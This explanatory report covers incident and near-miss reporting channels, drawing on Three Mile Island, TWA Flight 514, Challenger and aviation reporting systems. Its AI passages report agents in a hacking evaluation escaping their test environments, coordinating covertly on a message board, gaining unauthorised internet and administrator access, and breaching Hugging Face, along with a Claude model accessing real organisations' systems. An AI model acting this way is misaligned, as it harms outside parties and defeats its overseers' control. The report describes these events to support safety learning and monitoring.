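# Feedback Channels for Failures That Designers Did Not Anticipate

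## What is an unanticipated failure, and what does a feedback channel do about it?

A feedback channel carries reports of a failure from the person or device that notices it to the people who can change the system's design or how they monitor it. Designers can install alarms for the failures they have thought of, but they depend on someone telling them about the rest. Aviation, nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and medicine have run feedback channels for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now building their own.

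An invented case shows how a failure can get past working alarms. A hospital's ordering software checks every prescription for allergies, drug interactions and doses above 15 milligrams per kilogram. Somebody has switched the scale on the children's ward to pounds. A nurse weighs a 20-kilogram child, reads 44, and types 44 into a field that the software treats as kilograms. The doctor orders the maximum dose, the software calculates 660 milligrams instead of 300, and the order passes every check. A second nurse, drawing up the syringe, thinks it looks like a lot for such a small child. She finds the mistake, gives 300 milligrams and gets on with her shift.

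The checks rest on a design model, which is the designers' working picture of how the system behaves and can fail, as embodied in its hazard analysis, tests and alarms. This model includes allergic patients and doctors who order too much, but not wrong weights. An unanticipated failure is a failure, or a path to one, that the design model does not contain. An overdose caused by a wrong weight is therefore unanticipated, even though the designers had thought of overdoses and built a check for them.

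A model can also include two failures but miss the link between them. Engineers often estimate the risk of a complex plant by breaking it into parts and working out which combinations of part failures lead to an accident. The US National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), which compares safety programmes across several industries, warns that such an analysis may wrongly treat two events as independent. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. If the pumps share a power supply, the true figure might be once in 200. Records of real events would reveal the error, because double failures would turn up far more often than the analysis predicts.

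### Incidents, near misses and precursors

If the child had received 660 milligrams, the hospital would have had an incident, which is an event in which a system causs harm or crosses a limit set for it. Laws define the word more narrowly, and some leave out events that harmed nobody. Because the child was not injected with that dose, the hospital instead had a near miss, an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as an almost complete progression of events, one event short of an accident.

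A precursor is an earlier event that shares part of the causal path of a later accident, and it can seem insignificant when it happens. If the same scale leads to an overdose for a child on another ward next month, the pressing of the unit button and the second nurse's catch were both precursors.

Usage of "near miss" varies a good deal. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and places them in a sequence that runs from a hazard (the scale can show pounds) through a situation (nurses weigh children on it) to a near miss or a harm event. For the chemical industry, *Near-misses predict future incidents* (CCPS, 2026) gives as examples an outdated operating procedure and a pallet of raw materials left on the dock for several days. Both are much more than one event away from an accident. At the strict end, the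 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's precursor programme selects an event for further analysis only if it implies a chance of core damage above one in a million.

A strict definition of a reportable event keeps the number of reports manageable, but somebody has to write it in advance and can base it only on the design model. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that a programme that defines reportable events too precisely may miss serious ones, especially those nobody anticipated, and that a precise definition may be impossible for a new technology. It cited chemical plants where staff noticed events that managers would have wanted to hear about, but did not report them because the events did not fit the programme's definition.

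### Unanticipated by whom?

The nurses on the ward may have known for years that the scale sometimes switches to pounds. They check the unit, correct it and carry on. The scale's manufacturer, which put the button there, might have predicted the failure if anyone had asked, but the software's designers did not anticipate it. Whether a failure is unanticipated therefore depends on whose expectations we mean. Here, "unanticipated" means missing from the model held by the people who design the system and its checks, even if others know about the failure.

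Sometimes the people who know about a problem are outside the organisation. The National Academy of Engineering committee drew on work by the disaster researchers Turner and Pidgeon, who described cases where outsiders foresaw a disaster and complained, but their complaints were dismissed. In one case, a landslide of mine waste killed 144 people. Wei and Heim cite a study of one emergency department in which healthcare providers' reports identified new incidents most often, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped identify them.

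When someone already understands a failure, the feedback channel mainly has to get that knowledge to a designer. If nobody understands the failure yet, the channel has to carry something much vaguer, such as a nurse's feeling that a syringe is too full, and the understanding comes later, if at all.

### Why alarms share the gaps of the design

A monitor is an automated check that reads a system's activity and raises alerts. To build one, an engineer usually has to specify what it should look for, based on the design model. The National Academy of Engineering committee found that automated surveillance generally detects only unambiguous signals that are easy to monitor and already known to lead to accidents. More monitors of the same sort add little. For example, if a patient's weight is recorded incorrectly, ten dose checks that all read that weight field will all pass the same wrong dose.

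Tests have the same limit. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that safety assessments before an AI system's release cover the failures people anticipate, while real use brings unexpected behaviour, attacks and purposes that nobody tested. Monitors that flag activity simply because it is unusual avoid part of this problem, but someone still has to choose what they measure.

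The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated this limit in general form as the law of requisite variety. "Variety" is the number of different states that something can take. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states that the more different actions a control system has available, the more different disturbances it can compensate for. Suppose that six different faults can get into a drug order, that the software has three possible responses, and that each response corrects at most one fault. The software can then produce the correct dose for at most three of the six faults, no matter how it selects its responses.

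More exactly, if no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With six faults and three responses that is two, and perfect control means one. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, and the law reads

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) that of disturbances and V(R) that of responses. K stands for any variety that the system absorbs passively, with no response at all.

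Having enough responses is also of no use to a regulator that cannot tell the disturbances apart. The ordering software cannot distinguish a 20-kilogram child whose weight was entered as 44 from a child who really weighs 44 kilograms, so both get the same treatment. The second nurse had variety that the software lacked, because she could see the child.

People often quote the law in a stronger form, which says that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects that version because it leaves out K, the passive protection. A bacterium copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. A hospital could stock the drug only in small vials, which would make large overdoses awkward whatever their cause. The law therefore doesn't require a separate alarm for every failure. But when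 neither the alarms nor the passive protection handles a failure, control has to come from somewhere else, and on the ward it came from a person.

### Correcting an error and changing the rule

The second nurse protected one child but left the scale as it was. The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called this kind of correction single-loop learning. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) illustrates it with a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which corrects errors within its existing instructions by turning the heat on or off. Double-loop learning would include examining whether the room should be kept at 68 at all. On the ward, changing 660 milligrams to 300 is single-loop. Setting the scale permanently to kilograms, or having the software flag a weight that is implausible for the child's age, is double-loop, because it revises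 the assumptions behind the checks.

Single-loop learning is enough for most errors, but organisations build their information systems for little else. Argyris classed quality control systems, and the audits of those systems, as single-loop. He explained this partly by the limits on how much information managers can absorb. They set a standard with a tolerance around it and step in only when results fall outside. The figures they receive have to be abstract enough to compare across departments, so they leave out how any one event came about. A hospital's monthly count of dose alerts would not include the near miss on the children's ward.

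One of Argyris's cases is a large newspaper whose top managers competed with one another and believed that a new structure and a tighter financial information system would fix the problem. A year after they had installed both, some errors were gone, but the new system had made the harder ones less visible. Argyris drew on organisations he had studied or advised, so his evidence shows that the pattern occurs, but not how often.

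### The stages of a channel

The correction on the ward leads to a change in the design only if several steps succeed in order. A person or a monitor has to notice the event, recognise it as significant and report it. People then have to triage the report (sort it by urgency), investigate it, change the design, confirm that the change works and tell others who run similar systems. In *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry*, Phimister and colleagues (2003) developed their own seven-stage framework from more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites, so that a site could find the weak stages in its programme.

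Noticing a problem is different from recognising what it means. The second nurse noticed the dose, but she may have thought a colleague had made a mistake, which would give her no reason to write to a software company. The same can happen to experts. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw its AI models escaping a test environment in late May 2026 and let the evaluation run, and that OpenAI later said earlier signals could have prevented the breach of the AI company Hugging Face that followed.

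Triage is especially difficult for unanticipated failures. If the nurse does file a report, the safety office reads something like "wrong weight entered, no harm", and nobody there yet knows about the scale. Ranking reports by calculated risk may not help, because the calculation needs a model of how the event could lead to an accident, and the model doesn't include this path. Only an investigator who goes to the ward and looks at the scale is likely to find the unit button.

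Recent events at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrate the last stages. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of old test records found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and it urges other AI laboratories to do similar reviews. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic also built a classifier that detects in real time when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a human. That path to failure is now part of the design model, and the new monitor will be good at detecting it if it happens again.

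### How the losses multiply

An event changes the design only if it survives every stage, so the chance of that is a product:

P(change) = P(noticed) × P(recognised, given noticed) × P(reported, given recognised) × …

and so on to the end, each factor being the chance of passing one stage for events that have passed all the earlier ones. This is the ordinary chain rule of probability. It holds whether or not the stages influence one another.

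In an illustrative case with the stages grouped into four, staff notice 60% of the events of a given kind and report 40% of those. Triage judges half of the reports important, and engineers act on half of those.

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06

Six events in a hundred lead to a change, although no single stage looks very bad. Perfect noticing would raise the figure to only 10%, while perfect reporting would raise it to 15%, so improving the weakest stage helps most. A long series of stages can lose most events even when each stage works fairly well. If seven stages each pass 80% of the events that reach them, about 21% get through all seven.

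Repetition helps, since near misses usually far outnumber accidents. If each event has an independent 6% chance of leading to a change, ten events give a 46% chance that at least one will, and fifty give 95%. Assuming independence makes these figures too optimistic, probably most of all for unanticipated failures. If the reporting form has no place for a kind of event, or everyone on the ward regards the scale as just a nuisance, every such event stops at the same stage.

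The factors also affect each other through workload. Suppose a campaign doubles reporting in the example from 0.4 to 0.8, but the safety office was already reading as many reports as it could. If the office chooses which reports to read roughly at random, the share it judges important falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the product is 0.06 again. The product would be higher if the office triaged well, and could be lower if many of the new reports were trivial.

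Real channels reach this limit. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which US aviation staff send confidential reports, was receiving about 2,900 a month in 2002 and had the resources to log only 15 to 20% of them, according to figures in the National Academy of Engineering volume. Automated alerts create the same burden, and Sidhu and colleagues expect sensitivity and workload to become harder to balance as AI systems grow. People who receive too many alerts may start to ignore them, which also lowers the chance of recognition near the start of the chain.

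A stricter filter that keeps whatever resembles known dangers will tend to discard unanticipated failures first. The National Academy of Engineering committee's answer was that even a programme with strict definitions and a high threshold may need an exception that lets people report something new and unexpected if they judge it to be severe.

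## What happens when a warning exists but does not reach the people who could act?

Somebody had seen a similar event and told colleagues about it before each of three failures: the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974, and the breach of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Each warning stalled at a different stage of the feedback channel.

### Three Mile Island: no new instructions

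On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, lost the water supply to its steam generators. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve's controls had sent the signal to close.

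Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, because the water level in one tank was rising and they had been trained to avoid overfilling the system. But the level was misleading, and much of the core was uncovered as water in the reactor turned to steam. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the flow.

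Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, nearly the same thing happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor also came from Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the water level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse, describes the first 20 minutes as virtually identical to those at Three Mile Island. Derivan then realised what was happening, and the crew closed a second valve behind the stuck one. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, and the event had no serious consequences.

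Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that if the same event had happened at full power, it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the core would have been uncovered. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The department that dealt with customers worried that following his instructions would overfill the system and referred the question to another manager. No instructions went out. An NRC official pointed out the likely operator error in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large electricity producer, sent Babcock & Wilcox his own analysis that April. The company took nine months to answer him and never told the utilities that ran its reactors.

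People had noticed, reported, investigated and largely understood the event, but the investigation did not lead to a change. The Kemeny Commission called this a lack of "closure" because people in the industry often raised important safety issues and studied them to some depth but did not resolve them.

Even if Babcock & Wilcox had sent a letter, the warning might not have reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Analysts there with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants and sometimes took months to pass one on. The person in the training department who reviewed the summaries often took several more months. The department taught one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

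The plant had its own warning about a year before the accident, when the relief valve stuck open there too. The utility responded by installing the indicator light. Most warnings don't lead to a design change. This one did, but nobody made sure that the change solved the problem. The light showed only the command sent to the valve, when operators needed to know the valve's position.

### TWA Flight 514: a lesson that stayed inside one airline

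On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 diverted to Dulles Airport, near Washington, in bad weather. When it was 44 miles out, the controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. The side view on the crew's approach chart began six miles from the runway and showed a minimum of 1,800 feet, while the overhead view showed 3,400 feet farther out. The captain noticed the 3,400-foot figure during the descent, but the crew decided that their clearance allowed them to go down to 1,800. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

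The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231* explains that the pilots expected the controller to keep them higher if the ground required it, while the controller considered the pilots to be doing their own navigation and therefore responsible for staying clear of the ground.

About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach. They descended to 1,800 feet too early, landed safely, and realised their mistake when they looked at the chart again. The captain reported it through an anonymous programme that their airline had started that January, with a promise not to punish anyone for what they reported.

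The airline took the report seriously and contacted the Dulles tower. Its representative came away believing that controllers would issue this clearance later in the approach and watch the flights on radar when they had time. The airline also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. On that basis, it saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. It did send its crews a notice explaining that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own and that they should check the other minimum altitudes before descending.

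The notice contained what the TWA crew needed to know, but TWA's pilots never got it. The channel produced a change within one company but failed at the last stage, which was telling others who run similar systems. The warning also didn't reach the FAA, which controlled the wording of clearances and could have removed the ambiguity for everyone. The FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report an unsafe procedure of this sort. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation notes that the crash prompted calls for confidential reporting systems, and the FAA announced one the following May.

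Asking a few pilots to read the chart was also a weak test. If one pilot in ten would misread it, five pilots would still all read it correctly 59% of the time (0.9⁵). They were presumably also reading it on the ground with time to think, unlike the October crew.

Older warnings had reached the FAA without leading to a lasting fix. When the US Air Force questioned the procedure in 1967, the FAA replied that it would require controllers to include altitude information in approach clearances, but the change it made did not require that. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA about clearances without an altitude, calling the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers in an internal notice that December and cancelled the notice less than six months later. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any possible misunderstanding. The agency then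 changed its procedures so that controllers would issue altitude restrictions, roughly as it had told the Air Force it would seven years earlier.

### OpenAI: two sightings before the incident opened

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack. It ran AI agents (AI models that use tools to take actions over many steps) in closed environments, where they were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. While looking for answers between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that describes what its staff had seen beforehand.

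In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw internet access that the rules did not allow. The report does not record whom the team told. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and identified the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and the report gives no reason.

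On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the internal service they were using as their message board. Responders opened an incident the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used to gain control and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

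The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had not yet understood the broader implications for containing its models. Yet one team had seen the messages more than five weeks before 5 July, and the responders to the June alert had seen them eight days before.

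This channel failed at least three times. The May sighting either did not reach the people who ran incident response or reached them in a form they did not recognise as important. The June alert reached responders but failed at triage. The July investigation and repair dealt only with a compromised server. In Argyris and Schön's terms, the repair was single-loop because it corrected the fault but left in place the assumption that agents in separate tests would work separately.

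Part of the difficulty was that no team was responsible for this kind of event. Security teams expect intruders, and teams that study AI models' behaviour expect a model to misbehave within its own task. Here the company's own AI agents were cooperating across tasks to get around its controls. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident, and plans a common protocol that lists unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate.

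The connection with Hugging Face also took time to emerge. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. A new alert on 19 July started another investigation, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach, so the companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event.

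### How a deviation becomes normal

Broken handovers explain only part of this. Warnings reached people with some power to act on 27 June and at the FAA in 1970, but they judged that little action was needed.

The best-known account of such judgements concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the decision to launch for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and called what she found the normalisation of deviance.

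The original design did not allow for hot gas to damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, ran tests, concluded that a ring could lose a good deal more material and still seal, and noted that there was a second ring behind it. They formally accepted the risk and the shuttle flew again. Vaughan found that this sequence repeated: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and another launch. After each round, a little more damage counted as expected. The signs were hard to interpret at the time because some flights had damage and the next had none, and once damage was common it looked routine.

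Vaughan argued that managers had followed the safety rules, which allowed a group of competent people to widen the limits of what was acceptable one reasonable step at a time. She rejected the popular explanation that the managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. If she is right, finding and punishing a culprit would not have prevented the next case.

Three Mile Island had smaller examples. The plant's procedures told operators to close the backup valve if the pipe beyond the relief valve went above 130 degrees Fahrenheit. The pipe had been well above that temperature for weeks before the accident, and operators had left the backup valve open. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Operators were used to both conditions, so neither a hot pipe nor another lit alarm was going to worry them.

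Normalisation explains the OpenAI case less well, because only about six weeks passed between the first sighting and the breach. But OpenAI describes cheating by AI models as a common problem in training and testing, and the June alert concerned behaviour that looked like hacking during a test of hacking, so responders had an innocent explanation for it. That may be why they let the run continue, but this is a guess.

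### Near misses that look like successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, proposed a simpler mechanism that does not depend on an organisation. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. This report uses the term more broadly, to include cases like that of the nurse who caught the overdose through attention rather than luck. They hypothesised that people count near misses of the chance kind as successes and so feel safer afterwards.

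In one experiment, participants, including NASA staff, judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who had left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused trouble but the mission survived by luck. In the third, the flaw caused trouble and, without that luck, the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and lower after the failure.

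In another experiment, participants in charge of an imaginary Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on with a storm approaching. Everyone received the same data on failures, but the screens in the companion to Dillon and Tinsley's paper show that only one group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk and felt the danger was lower. Participants in these imagined missions had nothing at stake, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a control room.

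It is perfectly reasonable to learn something from survival. What matters is whether the escape was clean. Suppose an engineer thinks a part is equally likely to be sound or weak. A sound part fails on 1% of uses and gets scorched on another 1%. A weak part fails on 25% and gets scorched on another 30%. Before any use, the chance of failure next time is 13%, the average of 1% and 25%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

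| What has happened so far | Chance of failure on the next use |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 13% |
| Three uses with no damage | 3% |
| One use that scorched the part without failure | 24% |

Anyone who records the scorched part as "flight successful" will revise the estimate in the wrong direction. The O-rings came back scorched.

People do not always make this mistake. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about a household facing a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Participants took more risk when they saw the earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer treated Davis-Besse as a disaster that almost happened when he asked what the same mistakes would have done at full power.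 An incident form could easily include that question, though in his case the answer did not lead to action.

### Were the signals clear only afterwards?

All of this reasoning works backwards from a known disaster, and there is good evidence that people do this badly. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each outcome had been. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those he had told that the British won gave it 57%.

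Selection makes the problem worse, because investigators look for warnings that came before the accident and usually find some, while warnings that no accident followed stay in the files. If an organisation receives 500 warnings a year and one precedes a disaster, that one will look unmistakable afterwards, though it may have looked like the other 499 when it arrived. Vaughan's account is open to the same objection. Engineers routinely accept small departures from a design, usually after tests and usually without harm, but the term "normalisation of deviance" tends to be used for the cases that ended badly.

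One way to test a case is to set aside everything written after the accident and see what remains.

Even allowing for hindsight, there was substantial warning of the accident at Three Mile Island. Three people in three organisations described the operators' error in writing more than 11 months before it happened, and an engineer's memo named the consequence. A government-sponsored study of reactor risks in 1974 had also found small leaks much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated. The Kemeny Commission worked out from that study that the industry should have expected an accident of this kind by then, given its more than 400 reactor-years of operation. In hindsight, it is easy to overlook that staff at Babcock & Wilcox had a technical reason to fear that the proposed new instructions would do harm, and that somebody needed to resolve this disagreement before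 sending them.

The warnings about approach clearances were also genuine, since TWA wrote its letter more than four years before the crash. The other airline's decision in October 1974 is easier to defend. It had one report from a crew that had misread a chart, a handful of pilots who had read it correctly, and what it took to be an assurance from the tower.

The evidence on OpenAI is harder to judge because nearly all of it comes from the company's own account after the event. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the technical report shows that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI itself says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which is a weaker claim than Constantin's headline about preventing the breach. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its responders were handling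 in June, so outsiders cannot tell how much this one stood out.

Still, hindsight mainly distorts predictions, and the staff who saw the agents in May did not need to predict anything about Hugging Face. The agents were already on the internet, and by 5 July they had also taken over an internal server. Both were incidents in their own right because they crossed limits the company had set.

The hindsight objection is also about probability, and a decision to act depends on cost as well. A precaution is worth taking if

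C < p × L

where C is its cost, p the chance that it averts the accident and L the loss if the accident happens. The Kemeny Commission put the cost of Three Mile Island at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, assuming that the utility could repair the plant. Even if the Davis-Besse warning had only one chance in a thousand of averting such an accident, settling the argument and writing to the utilities was worth at least $1 million. The cost has to include the attention that each warning takes from all the others, which is why an organisation can't treat 500 of them this way. It could do so for the few that come with a description of how people would die.

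When the evidence is unclear, it also matters who has the burden of proof. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence, Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation, and the launch went ahead. The engineers' data were unconvincing partly because they had compared only the flights with damage to the boosters' O-ring seals, one of which had launched in warm weather. The presidential commission on the accident later looked at every flight and found damage on 3 of the 20 launched at 66 degrees or above, and on all 4 launched at 63 or below. These figures had been available that night, but nobody had put them together.

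OpenAI has since reversed that default for its own tests. The company now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive. Under that rule, if the 27 June alert had counted as severe, the responders would have needed a reason to let the run continue.

OpenAI also states that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. This estimate has its own hindsight problem, because OpenAI says its researchers used what they learned from the incident to make their monitoring better at catching the behaviour involved. The system's success on that failure is therefore poor evidence of how it would have done in July, when the failure was new.

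## How do reporting systems for people work?

The crew that descended too early at Dulles in October 1974 could tell their own airline but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976, gave everyone in US aviation a place to send such reports. Airlines, nuclear regulators and car factories run quite different reporting systems because they want different things from a report.

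### One report through the Aviation Safety Reporting System

In 2023 the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) sent the FAA a notice about the charts for one holding pattern, the oval that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA replied that its pilot and controller charts showed different turn directions and that it would correct them, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Suppose a captain turns right in this pattern, as her chart shows, and the controller tells her she should have turned left. No other aircraft is near. She may have broken a rule, and she doesn't know whether the controller will report her.

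To report a safety problem to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a person fills in a form on its website, with space for an account of what happened and a separate strip for a name and contact details. Anyone may file, including mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers, but pilots send most of the reports. Of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, 53% came from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 3% from controllers, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

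The form goes to NASA, the space agency, rather than the FAA, because the FAA can suspend the captain's licence. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage trust in the system. NASA has no power over pilots or airlines. It is also better placed to hear complaints about the FAA, which drew both of the conflicting charts. Wei and Heim point out that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad. But NASA is not fully independent of the FAA, which helps to fund the system.

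Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen the report within five working days. If it described a crime, NASA would pass the report and the captain's name to the FAA and the Department of Justice. If it described an accident, NASA would pass both to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board. Otherwise, the analysts decide how urgent the report is and whether to analyse it in full. They also combine reports of the same event into a single record. If the controller has filed one too, an analyst can see that both people were following a chart.

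An analyst may phone the captain to ask, for example, which edition of the chart she had. NASA then removes anything that could identify her, returns the strip to her with a date stamp, and destroys the original report. The FAA states that nobody has ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. But if a similar report raises a new question six months later, nobody can call her back.

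### What the captain gets in return

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) offers her two protections. The FAA will not ask NASA for her report or use it to punish her. The second protection matters if the FAA hears about her mistake from someone else, such as the controller. It may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

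- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent her report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip is her proof of the last point, as NASA keeps no copy.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the FAA has a 2% chance of learning of the mistake from someone else, and that the penalty would be a 60-day suspension. If she stays silent, she loses 1.2 days on average. If she confessed to the FAA with no protection, she would lose 60. The ban on using her report reduces the expected loss from filing to the same 1.2 days, and the waiver removes those too. Someone who has made an honest mistake is therefore slightly better off filing than saying nothing.

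The exclusions make her protection depend partly on luck. If the same wrong turn had ended in a collision, she could not have claimed the waiver.

### What NASA can do with it

NASA sends an alert bulletin about an urgent hazard to whoever can fix it, and a "for your information" notice about a less urgent one, like the holding pattern. It also discusses some hazards with the FAA in a monthly teleconference, but it cannot order anyone to act. Los Angeles airport replied to a notice about confusing markings that the area met the standards, but that it would repaint and enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another airport blamed a problem on wrong instructions from a ramp controller and said it was working with the controllers, but its reply changed nothing that the next crew would see.

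Most reports do not lead to an alert. By April 2026 the ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued just over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Other reports go into a public database, research studies and a monthly newsletter for pilots. The system received about 400 reports a month when it began, about 8,800 a month in 2023 (106,087 that year), and generally more than 10,000 a month in 2026.

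These totals say very little about how often anything happens. The number of reports of a given problem is

reports = flights × chance of the problem per flight × share of cases that someone reports

and NASA does not know the last factor. If reports of wrong turns rise from 50 to 100 a year, crews may be making twice as many mistakes, or the newsletter may have run an article about holding patterns. Total reports fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic cut air travel, and nobody should conclude from this that flying became safer. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions that people have often treated the database as a statistically valid sample when it is not one. The waiver probably skews it further, because it gives people an extra reason to report events in which they may have broken a rule.

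For an unanticipated failure this weakness matters less. One good report is enough to show that two charts disagree.

### Putting the regulator at the table

The captain's airline may also take part in the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which the FAA describes in *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). Under ASAP, her report goes to a committee with one member from the company, one from the FAA, and one from her union if she has one. The committee can interview her, investigate, and recommend anything from retraining to a change in company procedures.

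The committee decides by consensus, meaning that every member can accept the decision, even if it is nobody's first choice. If the members cannot agree on a report that involves a possible violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it into the programme. Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the person who sent it if she completes any training the committee asks for.

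The programme does not cover reckless or intentional violations, or reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification. If the committee excludes a report for alcohol, the FAA can use everything in it as evidence. If it excludes one for recklessness, the FAA learns only basic facts such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and has to investigate for itself. The FAA's representative may therefore know exactly who did what, but the rules restrict how the agency can use that knowledge.

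This arrangement is better than the ASRS at the later stages of the channel. The company may decline a recommendation, but the programme's manager must then record why. Each year the committee checks whether earlier fixes worked and whether the company has since undone them, for example by rewriting a manual. A similar check at Three Mile Island might have caught the misleading indicator light.

A company programme can also keep a lesson inside one airline, repeating the failure of 1974. Airlines partly remedy this by forwarding their ASAP reports to the ASRS, according to a NASA (2021) presentation.

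### Turning a mandatory report into a probability

Reporting is mandatory for nuclear plants in the United States. The federal rule *Licensee event report system* (eCFR) gives a plant's operator 60 days from discovery to send the NRC a written report of any listed event. A companion rule requires immediate notification of emergencies and some other events.

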